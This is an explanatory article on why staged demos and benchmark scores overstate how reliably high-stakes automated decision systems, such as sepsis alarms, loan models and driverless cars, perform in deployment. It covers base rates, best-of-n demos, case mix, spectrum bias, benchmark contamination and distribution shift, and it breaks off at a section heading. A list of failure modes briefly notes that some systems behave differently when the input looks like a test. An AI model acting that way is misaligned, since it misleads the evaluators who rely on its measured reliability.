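# Why demo performance is a poor guide to deployment reliability in high-stakes automated decision systems

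## What a demonstration shows and what a deployment requires

An automated decision system is software that uses information about a case to make, or largely settle, a decision about it, such as whether a nurse checks on a patient now, an applicant gets a loan, or a car brakes. Buyers and the public tend to first see one in a demonstration, or demo, where someone who wants it to succeed picks the cases or at least knows them in advance. In deployment, the system handles real cases as they arrive, and its decisions have consequences for people. A system can do very well in a demo and poorly in deployment, and it is hard to tell from the demo alone how much worse it will do.

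A decision is high-stakes when it affects a person's health, money, liberty or safety. American regulators define the category more precisely. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls a federal agency's use of AI "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify with or without human oversight. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that the rules of California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and that the "significant decisions" in those rules include lending, housing, employment and healthcare.

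The definition is harder to apply when a person signs off on the output. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), an output generally isn't the principal basis of a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. A use can still meet the definition when a human is involved, since a clerk who accepts scores all day without reviewing them has presumably left the decision to the software.

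A typical high-stakes system in medicine is a hospital alarm that scores inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In welfare, it might be a program that scores benefit claims for fraud and stops payment on the suspicious ones. Other examples are a model that approves or refuses loan applications and a driverless taxi. Credit and insurance both appear in OMB's definition, as summarized by the consultancy ML Strategies (2025).

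### Four kinds of evidence

To argue that such a system works, people can point to a staged demo, a benchmark score, a validation study or a record of actual use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key, used to compare systems. A validation study runs a finished system on cases from the kind of setting it is intended for.

| | Who picks the cases | Who knows the right answers | What follows from an error |
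|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demo | The presenter | The presenter, usually beforehand | Embarrassment, or another take |
| Benchmark | The people who built the test set | Its builders, and anyone who has seen the answer key | A lower score |
| Validation study | A sampling rule, such as every patient admitted in one year | The researchers, who withhold the answers from the system | A worse result on paper, if the study uses past records |
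| Deployment | Nobody: the cases turn up | Often nobody at the moment of decision, and sometimes nobody ever | Possible harm to a person |

The distinctions between the rows are not sharp. For example, a demo is somewhat better evidence if the audience can type in its own questions, because the presenter no longer picks all the cases.

Deployment yields good evidence only if somebody records the right things. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that in automated driving, the conclusions field data can support depend on the logging, the reporting rules and the definition of a failure, which may have served some other purpose. For example, nobody can calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes without also knowing how many miles were driven.

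### From "it can" to "it will, at this rate"

A demo in which a car drives itself across town with no hidden operator proves that a machine can do it and shows engineers that the problem is worth their time. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described such a demo to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto that was basically perfect. Karpathy "thought it was very close", but it took many more years. The field's first demos date to the 1980s and include a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

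He explains this with what he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time, which is about what a demo needs, has one nine. A system that works 99% of the time has two, and in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the last. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb. He gives no measurements for it, and he isn't sure whether Tesla got through two nines or three in his five years there. Whether or not the rule holds, a car that botches one trip in ten will still drive nine visitors out of ten without a mistake.

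In the ordinary sense of "can", one genuine success is enough to show that a system can do a task. Some philosophers also require reliability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that definition, one good drive shows only that the car could handle that drive.

Even then it may be unclear what the system can do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits several general descriptions, which imply different results for the next case. A program that answers ten legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text attached. The ten answers don't show which, and a hundred more of the same kind might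 not either.

The ambiguity of a demonstration matters less with a human candidate, because human skills tend to go together, and someone who can handle the hard case can usually handle the easy one. AI systems tend to have uneven capabilities, which *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) calls "jagged" profiles, so people can't reliably guess where a system will struggle. This is probably much of the reason demos persuade people more than they should.

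A deployment requires a more detailed claim than a demonstration does, namely that the system will perform a given task at a stated rate under stated conditions. This property is usually called reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also requires a stated period and operating conditions, a definition of failure, and documented evidence. It says that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

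*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also considers how severe failures are, as aviation and nuclear engineers do. It keeps its safety score out of the overall average because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average. Together, these demands give a usable definition of reliability as the probability of acceptable behaviour over the stated conditions of use, with an account of how bad the failures are.

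Acceptable behaviour can include declining to decide. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. They also hold that evidence about a system no longer holds when conditions change. For example, Google's flu predictor, which estimated outbreaks from search queries, was accurate at first, but by 2013 it overpredicted flu by a factor of two, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. This seems to have happened partly because Google's changes to its own product altered how people searched.

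Developers partly choose the conditions a system will face, so they can legitimately narrow its job until modest evidence of reliability is enough. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied companies that run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Practitioners in the study named reliability as their main bottleneck, but they still got agents into use by limiting what the agents did. Some agents could write bug reports for an engineer but could not touch the live system. Others served only the company's own staff, so errors did less harm and an expert was available.

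A benchmark score supplies the missing rate only for the benchmark's own questions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence is too weak to establish a difference on the wider set. Even that wider set consists of questions like the benchmark's, which may bear little resemblance to the patients a deployed system sees. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that any inference from score to capability already rests on a theory of what being capable at the task means, and they find that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

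Reynolds lists four things that one can measure: the model's answers on the benchmark, the output of the product built around it, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences for people once a policy puts that work to use. Good evidence about one of these is not evidence about the next unless the cases, conditions and outcomes match. For example, he cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Buyers face a similar problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that a provider's evidence of general capability does not establish whether the local workflow preserves the conditions of the test.

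Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often systems with strong scores prove less useful in deployment than those scores suggest. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases in which strong scores did not translate into real usefulness (25 by a second count in the same paper). Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered these cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection can show that it recurs across fields but not how common it is.

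### Measuring the errors

Many high-stakes systems flag some people and not others. Three measures of how well they do this are sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (PPV). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. PPV is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is what a nurse or fraud investigator who receives a flag wants to know.

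The fourth measure, AUC, applies to systems that give each case a score. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two septic patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without sepsis score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The septic patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

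PPV depends on something that the other three measures leave out: the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are true cases. The formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

A system might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A presenter who wants a lively demo may well show about as many sick patients as healthy ones, whereas perhaps 3% of patients on the ward have the condition.

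| Out of 1,000 patients | Half have the condition | 3% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 27 |
| False flags | 50 | 97 |
| PPV | 90% | about 22% |

The software is the same in both columns, and so is its overall accuracy, with 900 right answers out of 1,000. But nine in ten flags are right in the demo and just over one in five on the ward, because the ward has many more healthy patients who can be wrongly flagged. To reach a PPV of 90% on the ward with the same sensitivity, the system could make only 3 false flags among the 970 healthy patients, which means a specificity of about 99.7%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since a program that never flags anybody is 97% accurate at a 3% base rate.

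Whether 22% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a nurse spends two minutes checking on the patient, 97 false alarms may be acceptable for catching 27 people out of 30. But if a flag stops a family's benefits, the same error count means that 97 families are left without money. The four measures count errors without accounting for how much harm each kind does, so someone still has to judge that.

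### Where the inference can fail

The base-rate calculation is the friendliest version of the problem, since it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay put when the system leaves the demo. Often they don't, and other things go wrong besides:

1. Whoever chose the test cases chose clearer or easier ones than real use brings, and the score comes out too high.
2. The new site differs from the place that supplied the data, as hospitals have found with a sepsis alarm.
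3. The dangerous cases are rare, and a run of error-free trials puts only a loose ceiling on how often the system fails.
4. Some people gain by fooling the system, and some systems behave differently when the input looks like a test.
5. The same system gives different answers to the same case on another run, or when someone words the case differently.
6. Confidence scores fail to mark the errors, so a wrong output looks just like a right one.
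7. The people who use or check the output change the result, sometimes for the worse.
8. The decision itself hides the error: a borrower whom the lender wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay.

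## How choosing the cases raises the score

A presenter can make a system look better without changing it by choosing which attempts or cases the audience sees. This need not be dishonest, since a company has sensible reasons to film until it gets a clean take, and a research team has sensible reasons to recruit patients whose diagnosis is certain. The score still comes out too high, and one can often estimate by how much.

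### Showing the attempt that worked

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt has no influence on the next. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system succeeds 40% of the time, a presenter who films five attempts has about a 92% chance of recording at least one success.

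A successful attempt selected for a demo is real, but it does very little to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. Suppose one system succeeds 40% of the time and another succeeds 90% of the time. If each gets a single attempt, the better one is 2.25 times as likely to succeed, so a success is decent evidence that the audience is watching the better system. If each gets five attempts and the audience sees only the best, the better one is about 1.08 times as likely to show a success, which is almost no evidence. The audience usually doesn't know how many attempts there were.

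Retakes matter even more in a demo with several steps. A system that succeeds at each step 40% of the time has about a 0.4% chance of completing all six steps of a live demo. If the presenter films each step up to five times and cuts the good takes together, the chance of a flawless video is about 62%.

The formula holds only when failures are random, and some aren't. If a system misreads a certain photo every time, retrying won't help, so the presenter has to swap the photo, a change the audience also can't see.

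The success rate behind a demo rarely becomes public, but Apple's voice assistant Siri is a partial exception. In June 2024 Apple showed new Siri features that it later delayed. The Edge Malaysia's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* carried a Bloomberg account of an internal meeting where the head of the Siri group told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Those figures come from a leak, but Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later said in an interview covered by 9to5Mac that the features had worked internally, though not well enough.

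Critics had called the 2024 presentation a concept video, while Apple executives insisted that it showed real software, 9to5Mac reported. The executives' account fits the leaked numbers. At a success rate of two-thirds, three takes give a 96% chance of at least one good one, but a customer who makes ten requests has a 98% chance of at least one failure. The reports don't give the number of takes, so three is only an illustration. Apple presented a revamped assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC*).

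In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, which Elon Musk promoted with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)". Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, later testified in a lawsuit over a driver's death that the car followed a predetermined route Tesla had mapped in 3D, and that drivers took control during test runs. He also said a test car hit a fence during attempts to show the car parking itself. CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video* and Claims Journal (2023) carried Reuters' account of the testimony.

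Elluswamy's defence was that Tesla meant the video "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. That is defensible as a claim about what engineers might build, but the video gave viewers no information about how the car would handle an unmapped road and no way to know about the failed runs.

Editing can also change the task itself. In 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a live conversation about what a person was doing with their hands. Google later admitted that the model was not responding to voice or video, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Staff had given it typed prompts and still frames from the footage. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, replied that the prompts and responses were all real and that Google had only shortened parts (Fortune, 2023).

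Even if every response was real, somebody at Google picked the frames, and picking the moment that matters out of a stream of video is a large part of the job the model appeared to be doing. The trade magazine Assembly also wrote that Google's researchers edited together successful responses, which would make it a best-of-n demo as well. That claim is the magazine's wording and is not part of the Google statement it quotes.

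### The share of hard cases

Suppose the presenter shows every attempt and cuts nothing. The result still depends on which cases are in the set. If cases come in several types, then

overall accuracy = (share of type 1 × accuracy on type 1) + (share of type 2 × accuracy on type 2) + …

Suppose a system is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones. If hard cases make up 5% of the cases tested, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%. If they make up 30%, it is about 87%. The error rate more than quadruples, from about 3% to nearly 13%, although the system's accuracy on each type of case is unchanged.

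The gap between the two scores is the difference in accuracy between the types (39 points) times the difference in the share of hard cases (25 points), or just under 10 points. So a skewed set of cases doesn't distort the score if the system handles all types equally well. It distorts the score most when the system is excellent at routine work and poor at everything else, as AI systems commonly are.

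The mix can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival system is right on 96% of routine cases and 90% of hard ones.

| Share of hard cases | System A (99% routine, 60% hard) | System B (96% routine, 90% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 96% |
| 9% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 87% | 94% |

System A scores higher than System B when fewer than about 9% of cases are hard, and lower when more are. A vendor could honestly report that System A beat System B on a test set of mostly routine cases, even though a benefits office where a third of the claims are hard would be better off with System B.

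A buyer can redo this sum with their own mix of cases only if the vendor reports the accuracy for each type as well as the total. For much the same reason, Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to report results separately for each kind of user, goal and context. They call aggregation "itself a form of concealment", and one of the cases they list is SafeRent, a tenant-screening score that they say obscured disparities by race and between applicants with and without housing vouchers.

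Redoing the sum has two limits. The first is that the result is imprecise when the test set contains few hard cases. If 50 of 1,000 test cases are hard and the system gets 30 of those right, the result is compatible with a true accuracy on hard cases of roughly 46% to 73%. For a buyer whose mix is 30% hard, that means an overall accuracy between about 83% and 91%. The second limit is that the buyer can adjust only for types of case that somebody recorded. If the system fails on handwritten forms and nobody noted which forms were handwritten, the buyer can't adjust for them.

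### Obvious patients and healthy volunteers

The base-rate calculation in the previous section held sensitivity and specificity at 90% while the number of sick patients changed. But sensitivity is an average over people with the disease, who may be gravely ill or barely affected, and specificity is an average over people without it, who may be healthy or have a similar-looking condition. Changing the mix within either group changes that group's measure, even if the base rate stays the same. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias when it misleads. They described it in the 1970s, after several promising tests, including a blood test for the cancer marker carcinoembryonic antigen, had disappointed doctors in practice.

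A more recent example is BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. Doctors measure it to tell heart failure from other causes of breathlessness. In a well-known study of emergency patients, the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%, but the doctors were already fairly sure about roughly three-quarters of those patients before they saw the result. Among the patients they were unsure about, who are the ones a doctor would need the test for, sensitivity was 88% and specificity only 55%, meaning that the test wrongly flagged 45% of those without acute heart failure.

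The effect is largest in case-control designs, where researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy" (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*), so sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. The advantage of this design is that researchers can be certain who has the disease. Borderline patients are more realistic, but researchers may not be able to establish whether those patients have the disease.

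Pavlou and colleagues cite Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 studies, which found that case-control designs overestimated diagnostic performance threefold. The threefold difference is in the diagnostic odds ratio, not in accuracy. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16. If the ratio tripled to 48 and sensitivity and specificity remained equal, both would be about 87%.

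So "threefold" can mean that a test that is really 80% sensitive and specific looks 87% sensitive and specific. On a ward of 1,000 patients, 3% of whom have the condition, a hospital relying on the higher figures would plan for about 122 false flags and get 194.

A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses estimated the inflation from this design at 4.9 times. That estimate rests on only five studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so on its own it doesn't establish that there was any inflation. The threefold figure is better supported, with an interval of 2.0 to 4.5. Both figures are averages, and the inflation for a particular test may be much larger or close to zero.

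Milder forms of selection have smaller effects. The same 31 meta-analyses suggest that the odds ratio comes out about 50% too high when researchers don't enrol every eligible patient in turn. Pavlou and colleagues illustrate this with ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. In a study that enrolled consecutive patients, emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies without consecutive enrolment reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%. One likely explanation is that the other studies left out patients who were hard to scan, though the clinicians may also have differed in skill.

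Researchers can also drop cases after the test has run. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that compared ways of handling heart scan segments that nobody could read. When the analysts counted every unreadable result as an error, the AUC was 0.93. Under the other approaches, which included leaving those results out, it was 0.96 to 0.99. The same thing can happen with any software that may decline to answer. If a system answers 800 cases out of 1,000 and gets 760 right, a vendor can report 95% accuracy, but the system has answered only 76% of all the cases correctly. The buyer should have both numbers.

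Some tests seem unaffected by the spectrum effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a test that looks for the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria. Removing four studies that had recruited separate control groups hardly changed the results, and the remaining five had a pooled sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The choice of controls may matter little here because someone with a different spinal disease has no more tuberculosis DNA than a healthy person. But the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

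Selection can also lower a score. If researchers leave out clear-cut patients because the confirming procedure is expensive or invasive, the test will look worse than it is. The upward bias probably matters more for AI. Pavlou and colleagues reported in 2021 that developers of image-reading software still typically validated it first on case-control data, because the design is convenient and the answers are certain.

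### Questions the system has already seen

Everything so far assumes that the system has not seen the test cases before. Leakage is when information about the test answers gets into the system before the test. For example, if a developer splits a hospital's X-rays at random into a training set and a test set, the same patient can turn up in both, and the software can then do well by recognizing the patient. Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, so leakage in their case, which researchers call contamination, usually happens because somebody posted the benchmark's questions online.

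The case-mix formula also covers contamination if we treat leaked questions as another type of case. Suppose a model is right on 70% of fresh questions and 100% of leaked ones, and 20% of the benchmark has leaked. Its score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%. In deployment, the model has memorized the answers to hardly any cases, so its accuracy on comparable cases falls to about 70%. The score alone doesn't reveal the leak, since a model that is right on 76% of fresh questions would get the same score with no leak.

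Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call contamination pervasive and cite documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old models. The paper contributes a formal model and data on what expert evaluators earn, so it gives much stronger support for the claim that contamination occurs than for any claim about how many points it adds to a current model's score. Esposito and Zhang also expect easy questions to leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

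Developers can inflate a score without seeing the answers by running the test many times and reporting the best result. For example, twenty versions of a system might all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a 200-question test, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty scores will be about 85% on average. With 1,000 questions, the inflation shrinks to between 2 and 3 points. It also shrinks if the versions make mostly the same mistakes, as slightly different versions of one system probably would.

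This is like the best-of-n demo, but with whole test runs instead of single attempts. Medical researchers do something similar when they choose the cutoff for a positive result after looking at the data. Pavlou and colleagues warn that this overstates performance, especially in small studies.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyze such problems as an engineer would analyze the ways a machine can break. They examined 26 popular language-model benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. They rated the severity of each from 0 to 1. Letting developers run the benchmark an unlimited number of times was rated 0.8, and letting them build the answer key or the grading software into the system under test was rated 0.9. Both ratings fall in the band where the benchmark could lose all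 its usefulness.

All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of the five dimensions that McGregor and colleagues scored. These scores are expert judgements about what could go wrong and do not measure how often it did. When five of the authors separately scored the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately. The list of failure modes is probably more useful than the exact scores.

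### When the remaining questions are too easy

A benchmark can also wear out with no leak at all. As systems improve, they all get the easy questions right, and those questions stop telling anyone which system is better. Researchers then say that the benchmark has saturated. Esposito and Zhang express this with a formula for how well a question separates the leading systems:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

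Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current systems, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability and falls off on both sides, because a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, is useless for comparing them. As c keeps rising, more and more of a fixed benchmark's questions end up on the easy side of the peak. This can happen quickly. Systems reached superhuman scores within eighteen months on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers built because systems were outgrowing an earlier set.

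Differences between scores matter most to a high-stakes buyer at the top of the scale, where they are also hard to measure. Suppose two systems score 98% and 99% on a 500-question benchmark. If those scores are accurate, the first system would make 2,000 wrong decisions over 100,000 benefit claims of similar difficulty, and the second would make 1,000. But on the benchmark they differ by only five questions, and chance or a few mistakes in the answer key could easily account for that.

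A saturated benchmark still gives a reason to reject a system that fails questions every competitor passes. But a score of 99% doesn't show that a system is ready for cases harder than those in the benchmark.

### Hidden and random test sets

Most of these problems have known remedies. If the evaluator keeps the questions secret, nobody can train on them. Allowing developers only one run prevents them from reporting the luckiest of twenty, and McGregor and colleagues estimate that restricting reruns makes that failure 70% less likely. Evaluators can also replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. Testing on a random sample of real cases, or on every case in a given period, prevents the presenter from choosing the cases and reproduces the actual mix.

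Much of this works for a demo too. The presenter can state the number of attempts beforehand, let the customer draw cases at random from last month's files, and show every result. A demo run this way is much better evidence than a polished video, even if the system gets a few cases wrong.

The remedies have drawbacks. As McGregor and colleagues point out, a benchmark that anyone can download helps researchers improve their systems faster. Keeping it secret loses that benefit and forces outsiders to trust whoever holds the answer key. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret but publishing the procedure for writing and checking them, under independent governance. They also expect too little investment in good questions, because few experts can write hard ones and a private benchmark company captures only part of the benefit its questions create. That prediction follows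 from their model's assumptions, but it seems plausible.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent saturation. In the formula, secrecy holds z down but c keeps rising, so even a perfectly guarded test becomes too easy, and people have to keep writing harder questions.

If hard cases are rare, a random sample will include few of them, so the estimate for them will be imprecise. Evaluators can fix this by sampling more hard cases and then using the case-mix formula to weight the results back to the real proportions. Cases with no certain answer are a harder problem. Evaluators who keep them have to decide what counts as correct, but dropping them reintroduces the selection that evaluators were trying to avoid.

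Finally, a random sample represents only the population it came from. A hospital that tests a system on every patient it admitted last year gets an accurate score for that hospital in that year. The same system may score lower at another hospital, even though nobody selected cases to raise the first score.

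## How performance changes at a new site: a hospital sepsis alarm

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm usually relies on results from other hospitals, whose patients, equipment and practices differ from its own. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it is used on.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A private clinic that treats mostly young, healthy people uses its records to train a model that predicts infections after knee replacement. A public hospital where many patients have other illnesses then uses the model, which may recommend antibiotics for the wrong people.

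### Three kinds of shift

X stands for the data the system has on a patient, such as temperature and blood results, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise. P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y) is the base rate of sepsis, and P(Y | X) is the chance of sepsis among patients with a given X. Any of these can change at a new hospital.

In covariate shift, only the inputs differ between sites, so P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the public hospital might admit more 80-year-olds than the clinic, while an 80-year-old with given readings is equally likely to develop sepsis at either site. If the model had learned the correct risk for these patients, its estimates would still be correct at the hospital. But the clinic treated few of them, so the estimates may be little better than guesses.

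Covariate shift can lower the AUC even if the model's risk estimates stay accurate. Suppose a score equals each patient's true risk. At one hospital, half the patients have a 1% risk and half have a 20% risk, which gives an AUC of about 0.75, counting ties as half. At another, half have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk, which gives an AUC of about 0.60. The second hospital's AUC is lower because its patients' risks are more alike, which makes the patients harder to rank. A lower AUC at a new site therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped working.

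If the base rate differs, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do the others, but one hospital has fewer septic patients. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all hold, and PPV falls for the reason given in the first section. Any score that the hospital reads as a probability also becomes wrong, but there is a simple correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

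For example, if a model predicts a 20% chance of sepsis for a patient at a hospital where 6% of patients get it, a patient with the same record at a hospital where 2% get it has about a 7% chance.

The hardest case is when P(Y | X) changes, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose doctors at one hospital order antibiotics only when they suspect an infection, and doctors at another give them routinely before surgery. An antibiotic order is a strong sign of sepsis at the first hospital and a weak one at the second. Adjusting for the base rate won't fix this; the model has to learn from outcomes at the new hospital. P(Y | X) also changes if the two hospitals define sepsis differently, even if their patients are identical.

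A real move from one hospital to another usually involves all three, and a single score from the new hospital can't separate them.

### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

A model can also do well in testing by relying on a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the disease only in the data its developers collected. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the images from the first show pneumonia but only 2% of those from the second. Software that can identify the hospital, perhaps from the scanner's typical contrast, can rank every image from the first above every image from the second. Its AUC on the pooled images would be about 0.76, even though it has learned nothing about lungs. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

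Testing on held-out images from the pooled data doesn't expose the shortcut, because the shortcut works on those images too. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes more generally that developers of X-ray software often test on images from the same source as the training data, so they overlook poor performance elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early large test of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Performance varied when the software moved between hospital systems.

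*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives more examples from the pandemic. Models trained on one collection of X-rays lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a collection from a single region, but models trained on one also did well on its own images and poorly on outside ones.

A drop like this is only indirect evidence of a shortcut, since the score can also fall because patients are harder to rank. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a more careful attempt to rule out other explanations. The researchers removed several known giveaways, such as large age differences between the groups, and cropped the images to the lungs, but the models still found cues specific to the source of the data. The researchers guess that these cues include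 the patient's position, since very ill people lie down for an X-ray, and the signature of a machine that a hospital used only on its COVID-19 ward.

These image models are old, but the problem comes from how people assemble data, so a newer model trained on the same collection could have the same problem. Models can also use patient demographics as a shortcut. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which radiology models that relied on demographic cues did worse in new settings.

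### Models that tie on the test set

A related problem is underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently in use (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*).

Suppose septic patients at the training hospital nearly always have both a fever and a fast heartbeat. One model relies mostly on the fever and another on the heartbeat, and they give almost the same answers on the test set. At a hospital with many frail, elderly patients, who can be septic without a fever, the first model misses cases that the second catches. The developer could not tell from the test scores which model to ship.

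Neither model has learned anything false about the training hospital, so this differs from a shortcut like the scanner's contrast, which has nothing to do with the disease. A good result at an outside hospital supports only the model that researchers tested there, because a retrained version may have the same test score and do worse at that hospital. This is a reason for caution with products that each buyer retrains on its own patients.

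### How often performance drops

Performance usually falls at a new site, though often not by much. Suleman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Only about a quarter lost 0.10 or more of AUC.

Their own review covers six studies of software that reads CT or MRI scans. Four report an AUC for both inside and outside data, and it dropped by 0.01 to 0.04, with a median drop of about 0.03. The biggest change was in a study that reported no AUC, which tested a program that looks for neck fractures. When researchers tried the program on older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%.

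In two of the six studies in Suleman and colleagues' table, specificity rose on outside data while sensitivity fell, although they describe outside performance as consistently lower. One possible reason is that the scores shifted down while the cutoff stayed fixed, in which case the hospital could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the cutoff. Developers can also reduce the drop in performance during training. A program that finds multiple sclerosis lesions had an AUC of 0.933 on outside data when its developers added artificially generated lesions to the training images, and 0.836 when they didn't.

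Few studies in other fields have checked how performance changes in a new setting. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies of software that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from signals such as voice, handwriting or brain scans. The median accuracy was 95.3% among the studies that reported one, but only 20 studies had tested a model on a different cohort, site or dataset. Performance fell in eight of ten comparisons between internal and external test results from the same study. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten would be falls about 5% of the time, so this is decent but not strong evidence that performance tends to fall.

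Some of that drop may come from how the models were chosen rather than from the new site. Pinto Neto and Pinho took the best-performing model from each study, so the inside scores are probably a little too high, as was the score of the luckiest of the twenty versions in the previous section.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for a single vendor, Epic Systems. Epic sells electronic health record software, has about 41% of the US inpatient hospital market, and offers customers prediction models that run on those records.

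| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (unplanned intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration model's average performance barely changed, although its AUC at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Differences in the patients studied partly explain some of the larger drops. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered people aged 65 or older and found 0.82.

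### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

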